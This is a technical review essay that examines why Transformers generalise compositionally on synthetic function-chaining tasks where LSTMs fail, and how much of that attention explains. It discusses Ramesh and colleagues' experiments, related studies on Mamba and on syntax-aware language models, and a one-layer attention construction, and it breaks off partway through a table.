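# Why Transformers generalise compositionally where LSTMs fail, and how far attention explains it

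## The claim and the two architectures

Compositional generalisation is the correct handling of combinations not seen in training, made of parts that were each learned there. For example, a person who knows what "twice" means and has just learned an invented verb, "to dax", can immediately act on "dax twice" (Baroni, 2019, *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*). Researchers have disputed since the 1980s whether neural networks can do the same, and the answer seems to depend partly on the network's architecture. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network. It processes a sequence one token (a word or other unit of input) at a time and stores what it keeps from earlier tokens in a fixed-size vector. The Transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, has no such vector. It relies on self-attention, which computes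 for each token a weighted sum of vectors from other positions in the same sequence.

Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, trained small Transformers and LSTMs on the same synthetic task, applying several functions in turn to a string of symbols. The Transformers handled combinations of functions that were absent from training, and the LSTMs did not. Ramesh and colleagues write that the LSTMs' failure "points to an inductive bias" that helps Transformers, and that this bias is "likely attributable to the use of Attention". The comparison with LSTMs supports the claim that architecture makes a difference. Their evidence for the role of attention comes mainly from inspecting trained Transformers, and they call the importance of the attention layers "our hypothesis".

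### What counts as a new combination

Take four symbols, a, b, c and d, and some functions that each replace one symbol by another. Function P turns a into b, and function Q turns b into d. The input "P Q a" then asks for P applied to a, and Q applied to the result, so the answer is d. In the terms of Ramesh and colleagues, P and Q are task tokens, which name the functions to apply, and a is a data token, to which the functions apply. A training sequence in the step-by-step format includes every intermediate result (P Q a b d), while one in the direct format gives only the final result (P Q a d). Suppose that the training set contains P followed by R, and S followed by Q, but never P followed by Q. A model that nevertheless completes "P Q" correctly for every symbol has generalised compositionally. For a model $M$ and any series of $L$ known functions, the general requirement is

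$$M(\tau_1, \tau_2, \ldots, \tau_L, u) = F_L(\ldots F_2(F_1(u)) \ldots),$$

where $\tau_1$ is the task token for the function $F_1$, and so on, and $u$ stands for the data tokens.

This definition concerns only outputs, so a model that had stored the answer to every possible combination would also meet it. The test is therefore informative only for combinations that the experimenters kept out of training. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) identifies a similar gap in the linguists' principle of compositionality, by which the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and on how they combine. The paper notes that the principle is empty without a theory of what the parts are, because a system that treats each sentence as one unanalysed part satisfies it.

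They therefore break the idea up into five separate tests, two of which recur throughout the literature. Systematicity is generalisation to new combinations of known parts, and productivity is generalisation to inputs longer or deeper than those in training. In *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2024), for example, a systematic model that has learned "red" and "car" separately can handle "red car", and a productive model that has learned "A and B" can handle "A and B and C". In the symbol task, "P Q" tests systematicity, and "P Q R" tests productivity if training stopped at two functions. With the longer input, the model must also work at positions it wasn't trained on and keep track of more steps, so a network can pass one test and fail the other. Ramesh and colleagues kept the number of function slots the same in training and testing, so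 their result concerns systematicity.

Systematicity became a central issue for neural networks in 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* argued that the human mind cannot be a connectionist network, as neural networks were then called. They observed that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also being able to understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English by memorising a phrase book might know one sentence and not the other, because one can learn any part of a phrase book without the rest, but real speakers are never in that position. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by arguing that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that the representations in connectionist models had no such internal structure. Their second argument, from productivity, was that a network gets more memory only by gaining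 units, which alters its connections and so makes it a different machine. They put little weight on this argument, since an opponent could deny that human abilities are unbounded. They also allowed that a network might implement a symbolic system. Their argument therefore leaves open whether some architecture, trained on ordinary examples, would come to behave systematically, which only experiments can settle.

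### Next-token training and inductive bias

Autoregressive training means training a model to predict each token from the tokens before it. For a sequence $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ and a model with weights $w$, Ramesh and colleagues minimise

$$L(w) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log p_w(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t).$$

If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.11 to this loss, and if it gives a probability of 0.1, the token adds about 2.3. During training, the model receives the true earlier tokens even when it predicted different ones. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes this practice, called teacher forcing, for recurrent networks. When the trained model generates a sequence, it continues from its own output. After "P Q a" it should produce b, and the next prediction then starts from "P Q a b". If it produces c by mistake,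 it will then apply Q to the wrong symbol.

Both architectures were trained on the same data with the same loss, so neither the data nor the loss can by itself explain why they differ. The training data also fit more than one rule. A model could learn to apply the named functions in turn, or it could learn a table with rows for "P R" and "S Q" but none for "P Q". These rules agree on every training sequence and differ only on the new combination. An inductive bias is anything that leads a learner to favour one rule over others that fit the training data equally well. It can come from the architecture, the initial weights, the optimiser or the size of the model. Baroni warns against treating modern networks as blank slates, because gates, attention and the encoder-decoder split all build in assumptions about how to process a sequence.

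### How earlier tokens reach an LSTM's prediction

At step $t$ an LSTM receives a vector $x_t$ for the current token and two vectors from the previous step, the cell $c_{t-1}$ and the output $h_{t-1}$. It computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g) \\
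c_t &= i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1} \\
h_t &= \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t
\end{aligned}
$$

$W$, $U$ and $b$ are learned weights, the same at every step. The function $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors component by component. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of each component of the old cell to keep, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new content $g_t$ to add, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell appears in $h_t$. A final layer then computes the probabilities for the next token from $h_t$. Together, $c_t$ and $h_t$ are the recurrent state, the fixed-size record of everything the network keeps from earlier tokens.

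PyTorch, a widely used software library, uses these equations. The original LSTM of the 1990s had no forget gate, and some later versions let the gates depend directly on the cell through peephole connections. In *LSTM*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) compared eight variants with a standard design that included peepholes, testing them on speech, handwriting and music. No variant was significantly better than the standard design, and the forget gate was one of the two components that mattered most.

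Now suppose an LSTM reads the sequence "P Q a". At the first step it stores information about P in its cell. At the second it must add Q while keeping P and a record of which came first. At the third step it reads a and must recover P from its state to predict b, while still retaining Q. At the fourth step it reads b and must recover Q from the same state to predict d, since $c$ and $h$ hold the only information it still has about P and Q.

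Substituting the cell equation into itself, with an empty cell at the start, gives the weight of each trace:

$$c_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \left(f_t \odot f_{t-1} \odot \cdots \odot f_{s+1}\right) \odot i_s \odot g_s.$$

Each later forget gate scales what token $s$ wrote into the cell. With gates at 0.9, 81 per cent of it is left after two steps and 12 per cent after twenty. Gates close to 1 would preserve it for much longer, and the LSTM was designed to make that possible. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the need with "The flights the airline was canceling were full", where the network must remember that "flights" is plural, despite the nearer singular noun "airline", until it reaches the verb "were". The gate $f_t$ also scales a component of the cell regardless of which token wrote to it. When the network needs Q and not P, it can separate them only if it stored them in different components, or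 in a pattern that its later computations can separate. An LSTM can do this, but it has to learn how to store the functions in a separable form as well as learning the functions themselves.

### How self-attention retrieves them

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the Transformer as a model for translation. In its self-attention layers, learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. With the queries of all positions stacked as the rows of a matrix $Q$, and the keys and values likewise in $K$ and $V$, the layer computes

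$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of a key vector. For a single position $t$ in a next-token model this amounts to

$$\alpha_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \mathrm{output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, v_s.$$

The product $q_t \cdot k_s$ scores how well the key at position $s$ matches the query at position $t$, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with the dimension of the vectors, since large scores would leave the softmax with almost no gradient. The sums stop at $t$ because a causal mask removes later positions; otherwise the model could copy the token it is supposed to predict. The formula was still standard in 2026, when *Adaptive Memory Decay for Log-Linear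 Attention* took it as the baseline to improve on.

In "P Q a", attention compares the query at a with the keys of P, Q and a itself. If the scaled scores are 3, 0 and 1, the weights are 0.84, 0.04 and 0.11, and the output consists mostly of the value vector of P. A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, restores the vector for a, so the position now holds both the function to apply and the symbol to apply it to. When b is added to the sequence, its query can give the highest score to Q, whose key and value are still available without any intermediate step having had to preserve them. The model also needs information about order to tell the first function from the second. The attention formula lacks this information, so Transformers usually add a position encoding to each token's vector.

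Turning "P with a" into b is work for the feed-forward layer, also called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which follows attention in each Transformer block. In the original model it is

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2,$$

applied to every position separately and with the same weights. It can compute a complicated function of what a position holds, but it moves nothing from one position to another. Within a block only attention does that. The division of labour sketched here, in which attention fetches the function and the feed-forward layer carries it out, is one that the architecture permits; whether training produces it is a matter for measurement.

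Vaswani and colleagues compare self-attention with recurrence by path length, the number of steps a signal must travel between two positions. The maximum path length is constant in a self-attention layer and grows in proportion to the sequence length $n$ in a recurrent layer, but self-attention must compute an $n \times n$ table of scores. Its keys and values also grow in number with the input while the weights stay fixed, which is roughly the expandable memory that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a network could not have. An LSTM performs another sequential update for every token, whereas the number of successive steps in a Transformer's pass over its input depends on its number of layers and not on the input's length. This can give the LSTM an advantage in state tracking, which means keeping a correct record of a situation that changes with every token.

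### Three questions that need different evidence

The statement "Transformers compose because of attention" combines several claims. One, about representation, is that some setting of the weights makes the architecture produce the right output for every combination. A mathematical construction can settle this without any training. A trained model may still fail to learn such weights, but it cannot succeed if none exist at the sizes in use.

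Training may not find such weights even when they exist. Ramesh and colleagues prove that a Transformer with $L$ layers can compose $L$ functions in the direct format, yet their trained Transformers failed to generalise on one direct-format task even with a large share of the combinations in the training set. They explain that gradient descent can instead settle on weights that only memorise the training combinations. Likewise, an LSTM's failure after training does not show that it could not represent the solution.

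Even if Transformers find the compositional solution and LSTMs do not, attention may not be the cause. A Transformer also has residual connections, layer normalisation (a rescaling of the vectors between layers), position encodings and separate feed-forward layers, none of which appears in the LSTM equations above. To isolate the effect of attention, an experimenter has to add it to a recurrent network or disable it in a Transformer, and change nothing else. Finding that attention is active in a Transformer that composes well is weaker evidence, because a Transformer uses attention for almost everything it does with more than one token.

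### Four models that go by two names

The models called "LSTMs" and "Transformers" vary between studies. An LSTM alone can serve as a language model, with input and output in one sequence. An LSTM model can also have an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which starts from the encoder's last state and generates the output. Jurafsky and Martin call that last state a bottleneck because it must hold all the information about the input that the decoder receives.

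Cross-attention removes the bottleneck. At each output step $i$, the decoder scores its previous state against the encoder's state $h^e_j$ for every input token $j$, turns the scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$ with a softmax, and takes the weighted average $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} h^e_j$. This is nearly the same operation as self-attention, and researchers added it to recurrent networks before the Transformer. An LSTM with cross-attention can therefore access any input position directly, though the encoder still computes each state recurrently.

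The Transformer of Vaswani and colleagues also has an encoder and a decoder, with self-attention inside each and cross-attention between them. A decoder-only Transformer drops the encoder and treats input and output as a single sequence under a causal mask. Ramesh and colleagues trained a model of this type, nanoGPT.

| Model | Attention | How the input reaches an output step |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM alone | None | Through the recurrent state |
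| LSTM with cross-attention | Decoder to encoder | Through the recurrent state, and directly from the encoder's states |
| Encoder-decoder Transformer | Self-attention in both parts, and decoder to encoder | Directly from the encoder's vectors |
| Decoder-only Transformer | Causal self-attention | Directly from earlier positions in the same sequence |

Ramesh and colleagues compared the first row with the last, so only one of their two models had attention. Many older benchmarks, such as SCAN, a set of simple navigation commands, require translating an input into an output, and studies that use them usually compare the two models in the middle rows. If a Transformer beats an LSTM that already has cross-attention, the presence of attention cannot be the reason. The cause would have to be self-attention, the removal of recurrence, or some other difference between the two designs.

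## Controlled experiments on next-token predictors

Ramesh and colleagues compared a decoder-only Transformer with LSTMs without attention. They designed a task small enough that they could list every combination of functions and know exactly which ones the training set contained.

### The task in full

Every input contains six data tokens, drawn at random from ten symbols, with repeats allowed. Each function is either a bijection or a permutation. A bijection replaces the symbol at each of the six positions using a single table, in which no two symbols have the same output. There are 10!, or about 3.6 million, such tables. A permutation keeps the symbols but reorders them, in one of 6! = 720 ways. Each function in the experiment has its own task token, which is an arbitrary label.

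The experiment used random tables, but arithmetic on digits is easier to follow. For example, the function "add 3 mod 10", which keeps only the last digit of each sum, turns the string 1 4 0 9 2 7 into 4 7 3 2 5 0. "Multiply by 3 mod 10" then gives 2 1 9 6 5 0. Applying the functions in the opposite order gives 6 5 3 0 9 4, so a model has to account for the order of the task tokens. A step-by-step sequence contains the two task tokens and all three strings, while a direct sequence leaves out the middle string. The two functions can also be combined into a single table, $x \mapsto 3x + 9 \bmod 10$, because a composition of bijections is a bijection. A model can therefore answer correctly on a training combination by storing the combined table for that pair of task tokens, without breaking it into its two functions.

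The main experiment chains five functions. Each of the five slots has four bijections of its own, and any slot can also hold the identity function, which changes nothing, so there are 21 functions in total. If every function stays in its own slot, there are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible chains, which Ramesh and colleagues call in-order compositions. If any function can occupy any slot, there are $21^5 = 4{,}084{,}101$, nearly all of them out of order. Every composition is a chain, so the task excludes expressions in which two branches meet, such as "add the result of P to the result of Q". The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2024 accordingly refers to compositionality "on linear chains".

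The training set always has 100,000 sequences, so a set with fewer compositions has more examples of each. Ramesh and colleagues tested each composition on 1,000 inputs and measured the share of correct symbols in the final six-symbol string. Guessing scores 10 per cent.

### Transformers trained step by step

With intermediate results in the training sequences, the Transformer needed very few compositions:

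| Compositions in training | Accuracy over all 3,125 in-order compositions (%) |
|---|---|
| 21 with at most one function other than the identity | 14 |
| The same 21, and 5 random ones | 76 |
| The same 21, and 10 random ones | 93 |
| 25 random ones | 75 |
| 50 random ones | 98 |
| 100 random ones | 100 |

These averages include the training compositions, but even 100 of them make up only 3 per cent of the total, so memorising them can't explain the result. The model in the first row had learned every individual function perfectly, yet it scored only 47 per cent on chains of two functions and 11 per cent on chains of five. This may be because a model can handle its 21 training compositions by looking for the only task token that isn't the identity, a shortcut that fails when there are two or more. Ten examples of real chains were enough to change what the model learned. In a further test,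 Ramesh and colleagues restricted the training chains to a single length, and the model generalised to most in-order compositions only when the chains contained at least three functions.

The result held for Transformers of different sizes. The standard model had 12 layers, 12 attention heads and vectors of length 120, but a model with one layer also composed new chains after training on 50. Very deep models did worse, which Ramesh and colleagues attributed to their being harder to optimise.

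In a variant where all five slots share the same four bijections, training on 50 random compositions gave a score of 100 per cent. However, some of the 3,125 chains compute the same function. For example, "P, identity, Q" does the same as "P, Q, identity". Removing such duplicates leaves 1,365 functions. A new chain may therefore be a function already seen in training, with its identities in other places. This can explain only part of the score, because a chain has at most ten equivalent arrangements, including itself, so 50 training chains cover at most 500 of the 3,125.

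### Functions in unfamiliar slots

This success depended on each function staying in its usual slot. The Transformer trained on 100 in-order compositions scored 100 per cent on in-order chains, but 11 per cent when one of the five functions came from another slot's set. Even when the chain contained four identities and only one displaced bijection, it scored 13 per cent, although it applied the same bijection perfectly in its usual slot. By Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard, the model resembles a phrase-book speaker who can use a word in only one position in a sentence.

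Training on displaced functions helped only partly. After training on the 21 basic compositions, 10 in-order ones and 100 out-of-order ones, accuracy on chains of five functions fell from 74 per cent with none displaced to 48 per cent with all five displaced. Even the lower figure is far above guessing on a set of about four million chains, most of them unseen. None of the training sets in this test led to reliable performance across the whole set.

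Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, turned this all-or-nothing contrast into a scale. They trained small Transformers of three layers on similar chains and varied how often each function occupied each position, skewing the training and test sets in opposite directions. As a measure of the mismatch they used

$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{test}}(T_j)\,\|\,P_{\text{train}}(T_j)\big),$$

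where $T_j$ is the task token in position $j$ of a chain of $k$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they move apart. Accuracy on new chains fell steadily as the mismatch grew, in the step-by-step format as well as the direct one. A Transformer's ability to recombine functions is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on where the functions stood in training. An experimenter who samples compositions at random, as Ramesh and colleagues did for their headline result, tests the favourable end of the scale.

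### The direct format

Without intermediate results, the same Transformer failed on chains of bijections. The training compositions now make up a large share of the total, so the scores should be compared with those of a model that memorised these compositions and guessed on the rest. Such a model would score $s + 0.1(1-s)$, where $s$ is the fraction of all compositions that are in the training set.

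| Functions composed | Compositions in training | Memorising and guessing (%) | Transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five bijections | 100 of 3,125 | 13 | 9 |
| | 500 of 3,125 | 24 | 21 |
| | 1,000 of 3,125 | 39 | 38 |
| | 2,000 of 3,125 | 68 | 66 |
| A permutation and a bijection | 50 of 625 | 17 | 41 |
| | 100 of 625 | 24 | 87 |
| | 250 of 625 | 46 | 99 |

With five bijections, the score never rose above the baseline. Even with a chain of only two bijections, and 500 of the 625 pairs in training, the Transformer failed on the other 125. But when one function was a permutation and the other a bijection, training on 250 pairs was enough for nearly perfect accuracy on all 625.

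Ramesh and colleagues attribute the difference between the formats to how much the network must compute in a single pass. In the step-by-step format, the model outputs the result of P and takes it as input before applying Q. In the direct format, the model must apply both functions in one pass, so Q must be available in a later layer than P. To also compute the reverse order, Q then P, the model needs another copy of P in a layer after Q.

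They use the coupon collector's problem to estimate how much extra training data these copies require. A collector who receives one random coupon per round needs on average $F H_F$ rounds to complete a set of $F$ coupons, where $H_F = 1 + \tfrac12 + \cdots + \tfrac1F$. Here the functions are the coupons and the training compositions are the rounds. In the step-by-step format, each composition shows all $L$ of its functions, so the model needs about $F H_F / L$ compositions, assuming that seeing a function once is enough. In the direct format, each of $L$ layers has to complete its own set, which takes on the order of $F H_F$ compositions. For 21 functions in chains of five, the estimates are about 15 compositions for the step-by-step format and 77 for the direct format.

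The observed gap is much larger than this factor of five, since 50 compositions gave 98 per cent in one format and 2,000 gave only memorisation in the other. The estimate also fits the experiment poorly because it assumes that any function may occur at any step. The failure occurred on in-order chains, where the first slot's functions always come first and no layer needs a copy of another slot's functions.

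Ramesh and colleagues offer a second explanation that fits better. A direct sequence shows only the product of five tables, and gradient descent has to recover the separate tables from many products, a problem they compare to finding a minimal set of generators for a group. Storing each product separately is an easier way to fit the training data. The model did have examples of the functions in isolation, since a random 2,000 of the 3,125 compositions would include about 13 of the 20 that consist of one bijection and four identities.

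Composing a permutation with a bijection avoids this difficulty. Symbol $i$ of the output is $b(x_{\pi(i)})$, where the permutation $\pi$ determines which position to read and the bijection $b$ determines what to write. Because one function acts on positions and the other on values, they can be applied in either order and neither depends on the other's result. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that this independence is what matters. Even so, a Transformer needed at least two or three layers.

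Pruthi and colleagues explain direct-format successes differently. They argue that such models usually succeed on a new sequence of functions only when it is equivalent to one from the training set. Their functions on strings of letters include one that keeps only the vowels, one that returns the most frequent letter, and one that sorts the letters. If a string's most frequent letter is a vowel, several orders of these functions give the same output. When they divided the data so that no test sequence had an equivalent in training, accuracy fell to near zero. They found no two equivalent sequences with six random bijections, so models could not rely on equivalence there, which agrees with the failure on bijections in the earlier study.

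But their account doesn't extend to the permutations. No two of the 625 pairs compute the same function, because a string of six identical symbols reveals the bijection and a string of six different ones then reveals the permutation. A Transformer can therefore learn new functions in the direct format, at least when the parts don't depend on each other's results.

### The LSTM results

For the step-by-step comparison, Ramesh and colleagues trained LSTMs of twelve sizes on 50 in-order compositions of five bijections, the setting in which the Transformer reached 98 per cent. Each cell shows percentage accuracy on the training compositions, then on new ones.

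| Layers | Width 120 | Width 256 | Width 512 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2 / 9.3 | 36.2 / 10.3 | 99.9 / 20.1 | 99.9 / 22.9 |
| 2 | 60.3 / 12.4 | 99.3 / 21.3 | 99.9 / 25.3 | 99.8 / 28.8 |
| 4 | 18.7 / 6.6 | 100.0 / 13.9 | 100.0 / 17.6 | 9.9 / 10.0 |

Seven of the twelve LSTMs learned the training compositions almost perfectly, but the best of them scored only 28.8 per cent on new ones. Because these models fitted the training data, their low scores on new compositions are the study's strongest evidence for a difference in inductive bias. The other five fitted the training data poorly or not at all, so their scores on new compositions are uninformative. The largest model, with four layers of width 1,024, still performed at chance after training, which suggests an optimisation problem.

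The measure may somewhat understate the LSTMs' ability, because it scores only the last string and an early mistake carries over into every later step. If a model generates each step from its own output, gets each symbol right with probability $p$ at each step, and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong symbols, its score after five steps is $0.1 + 0.9\left(\frac{10p-1}{9}\right)^5$. A final score of 28.8 per cent then corresponds to about 76 per cent per step. So the best LSTM may have applied most functions correctly in new chains but got the final string wrong because errors accumulated. Under the same assumptions, a Transformer that scores 98 per cent gets fewer than one symbol in a hundred wrong at each step.

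In the direct format, Ramesh and colleagues trained four LSTMs on 250 of the 625 pairs of a permutation and a bijection. The one-layer models scored 22.5 per cent at width 256 and 46.0 per cent at width 512, and the two-layer models scored 33.4 and 69.1 per cent at the same widths. The researchers conclude that LSTMs fail to compose in this format too, and state elsewhere that LSTMs "do not show any compositional generalization" in any of the settings.

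The two-layer LSTM's score of 69.1 per cent does not support so strong a statement. Ramesh and colleagues describe the setup as identical to the Transformer's, and the Transformer's score covers all 625 pairs, including the 250 from training. If the LSTM's score does too, memorising the training pairs and guessing the rest would give 46 per cent, which is exactly what the wide one-layer model scored. The two-layer model scored 23 points higher. Even if it made no mistakes on the training pairs, it must have got about 48 per cent of the symbols right on the others. If the score covers only new pairs, it got 69.1 per cent right on those. A model that used the right table but put the results in random positions would reach only 25 per cent. So the largest LSTM in this test generalised in part, though much less than the Transformer, which scored 99 per cent.

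If the scores cover all pairs, the two narrower models had not learned the training set either. The one-layer model that scored 22.5 per cent overall would have got at most 56 per cent of the symbols in its training pairs right. Accuracy was still rising with size at the largest model tested, so a wider LSTM might have done better.

### Moving the task token next to its output

The ICML version adds an experiment to those in the earlier preprint. In a step-by-step sequence, all the task tokens come first, so an LSTM has to store each one while it processes what follows. There are 11 steps between the first task token and the first symbol of its output, and 31 for the fifth. Ramesh and colleagues rearranged the sequence so that each task token comes directly before its own output: data, first function, first result, second function, second result, and so on. The model still has to store the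 string it is transforming, but it no longer has to store the functions or find the right one.

Seven of the twelve LSTMs trained on 100 compositions in this format scored between 84 and 89 per cent over all in-order compositions. The best, with four layers of width 256, reached 88.5 per cent. Only 3 per cent of the compositions were in the training set, so nearly all of this score reflects generalisation. Four other models, including all three of width 120, stayed at about 11 per cent, and the remaining one reached 53 per cent.

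Ramesh and colleagues stress that the LSTMs still fell short of perfect accuracy, and infer that long-range dependencies cannot be the only cause of their failure. That inference is fair, although by the calculation above the 11-point shortfall amounts to an error rate of about 2 per cent per step. The rise in accuracy from below 30 per cent to above 80 is more striking. When given the right function at the right moment, an LSTM could apply it in chains it had never seen. If attention is what helps the Transformer, much of that help may come from fetching the task token, which this format already does for the model.

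The LSTMs in the original format were trained on 50 compositions and these on 100, so some of the improvement may come from the additional compositions. Training an LSTM on 100 compositions in the original format would show how much.

### What the comparison controls for

Model size does not explain the difference. A Transformer with 12 layers of width 120 has about 2.1 million weights, excluding embeddings. An LSTM with four layers of width 256 has almost the same number if its input vectors are as wide as its state. That LSTM scored 100 per cent on the training compositions but 13.9 per cent on new ones. The one-layer Transformer that also composed new chains is smaller than either.

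The training procedure is less well matched. The Transformer trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) with a learning rate that warmed up and then decayed from 0.0003. The LSTMs trained for 150 epochs at 0.0003, with a tenth of the Transformer's weight decay. Ramesh and colleagues write that they tried to use "the best set of hyper-parameters", but 0.0003 is the only learning rate they report for the LSTMs. Several LSTMs never learned the training set, so other settings might well have changed some results in the table. Other settings seem less likely to close a 70-point gap for models that already fitted the training data, though weight decay and learning rate can influence which solution a network reaches when several fit.

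The experiments also leave open whether LSTMs need more varied training data. In the step-by-step format, Ramesh and colleagues trained Transformers on sets of 5 to 131 compositions, but trained LSTMs only on 50 compositions in the original order. The Transformer reached only 75 per cent with 25 random compositions. An LSTM might generalise with 500, in which case the architectures would differ in how much variety they need. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) gives this possibility some support. It reports that more data and larger networks led to compositional generalisation on several encodings of a task, provided that the training data covered the range of tasks well enough. It also proves that ordinary multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention, can approximate a broad class of compositional tasks with a number of neurons that grows only linearly with the number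 of parts. Attention is therefore not generally required to represent such tasks, although the proof does not show what an LSTM would learn from 50 compositions.

Above all, Ramesh and colleagues did not test attention separately. They trained no LSTM with attention over its earlier states and no Transformer with its attention disabled or replaced by something simpler. Any of the other differences between the two designs could therefore explain their different results. In the proceedings abstract, they write only that the attention layers "seem to select" the function to apply.

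### Later tests on recurrent models

*Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) reports the same gap between the two architectures in a different setting. A Transformer and an LSTM had to infer two rules from examples in their input and then apply both. When the examples included a mixed form of the two rules, the Transformer correctly answered 89.9 to 100 per cent of new queries of that form, while the LSTM correctly answered fewer than 32 per cent.

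Mamba, a newer recurrent architecture, gives a different result on a simpler task. Like an LSTM, it updates a fixed-size state from token to token, but a short convolution first mixes each token with the few before it. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, trained it on sequences containing a number, called the key, followed by two function tokens. With four functions there are 16 ordered pairs. Fourteen followed the ordinary rule of composition, in which the first function is applied and then the second. The pair "3 4" had an exceptional answer, and "4 3" never appeared in training. A model could treat "4 3" as the mirror image of "3 4" and give the same exceptional answer, or apply function 4 and then function 3.

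Mamba tended to give the compositional answer at almost every depth when its initial weights were small. With large initial weights it learned neither rule, and earlier work had found the same for Transformers. Inductive bias in this task therefore depends on both the architecture and the scale of the initial weights.

Chen and colleagues then looked for the part of Mamba that combined the key with the two function tokens. They cut the connections through which the recurrent component could pass these three tokens on to later positions, and the answers hardly changed. They then took the convolution's output vectors for a sequence with "4 3" and inserted them into sequences with other pairs. Nearly all the answers changed to the answer for "4 3". This showed that the convolution combined the three tokens, which it could do because they are adjacent.

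Mamba was tested on only one unseen pair, with 14 regular pairs in training, which is a much easier test than 3,075 unseen chains. But Mamba did compose known functions without softmax attention and without relying on its recurrent state. Like the LSTMs with rearranged sequences, it succeeded when the task put the function close to the symbols it applies to.

### Self-attention in size-matched language models

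Yoshida and Oseki (2022), in *Composition, Attention, or Both?*, came closer to varying attention alone, though with a different kind of test. They trained language models of about 16.6 million parameters on the same 1.8 million English sentences, with three random seeds for each model. Half of the main designs used self-attention and half used LSTMs.

The models also differed in the help they received with syntax. The plain LSTM and the plain Transformer predicted only words. Others generated the sentence together with its parse, through actions such as "open a noun phrase", "write the word *bird*" and "close the phrase". In the most elaborate designs, closing a phrase also triggered what Yoshida and Oseki call a composition function, a small bidirectional LSTM that merged the phrase's vectors into one. Later steps used that vector in place of the separate words.

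For the evaluation they used SyntaxGym, a set of tests for grammatical knowledge. After "The author next to the senators", for example, a model passes if it gives "is" a higher probability than "are". The mean scores, in per cent, were as follows:

| | Words only | Words and parse | Words, parse and merged phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-based | 56.6 | 72.5 | 81.1 |
| With self-attention | 48.1 | 75.4 | 83.8 |
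| Difference | −8.5 ± 3.7 | +2.9 ± 1.8 | +2.7 ± 3.1 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over the runs. Among models that saw only words, the Transformer did clearly worse than the LSTM. Among models with a parse, those with self-attention did slightly better, but for the models with merged phrases the advantage was smaller than its standard deviation. Merging phrases added more than 8 points with or without self-attention. Yoshida and Oseki conclude that attention helps when a model can attend to earlier structure as well as earlier words.

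These results are only indirect evidence about the attention hypothesis. SyntaxGym does not hold back particular combinations of words, so it measures grammatical generalisation in a broader sense than the symbol task does. Yoshida and Oseki also changed more than the attention mechanism when they replaced a two-layer LSTM with a three-layer Transformer, and they trained all the models with the same learning rate, which may have suited one architecture better than the other. Still, if self-attention gave a network a general preference for the structure behind its training data, the plain Transformer should not have come last. It had the same attention mechanism as the Transformers that composed bijections, but English sentences contain no task tokens to indicate which positions it should attend to.

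## Evidence from inside trained models on what attention does

Ramesh and colleagues propose that in Transformers trained in the step-by-step format, attention fetches the next task token and the data token, and the feed-forward layer looks up the result as if from a table. Their evidence is a mathematical construction, along with maps of attention weights and readings taken between layers in their trained models. They did not alter the inner workings of a trained model to see whether its answers changed. Other researchers have done so, mostly on different tasks.

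### A one-layer construction

In Theorem C.1, Ramesh and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist by writing them down for a simplified task with three functions and one symbol. For example, suppose P turns a into b, Q turns b into d, and R turns d into c. Given the prompt "P Q R a", the model should output b, d and c, one symbol per run.

Each position has a code, a vector that stands beside the token's own vector. Positions 1 and 4 have the same code, as do positions 2 and 5, and positions 3 and 6. Any two different codes are at right angles, so their product is zero. (The text of the proof pairs position $i$ with $i+4$, but its matrices pair $i$ with $i+3$, which is what the argument needs.) Attention uses these codes alone to set its weights, without a softmax:

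$$\mathrm{output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} (p_s \cdot p_t)\, V z_s.$$

Here $p_s$ is the code of position $s$, $z_s$ is the whole vector at that position, and the matrix $V$ keeps task tokens and deletes everything else. At position 4, which holds the data token a, the weight is 1 for positions 1 and 4 and zero for the others. Position 1 contributes P. Position 4 contributes nothing, because $V$ deletes data tokens, but the residual connection then adds the token a back.

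| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | P | Q | R | a | b | d |
| Position with the same code | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Contents after attention | P | Q | R | a and P | b and Q | d and R |
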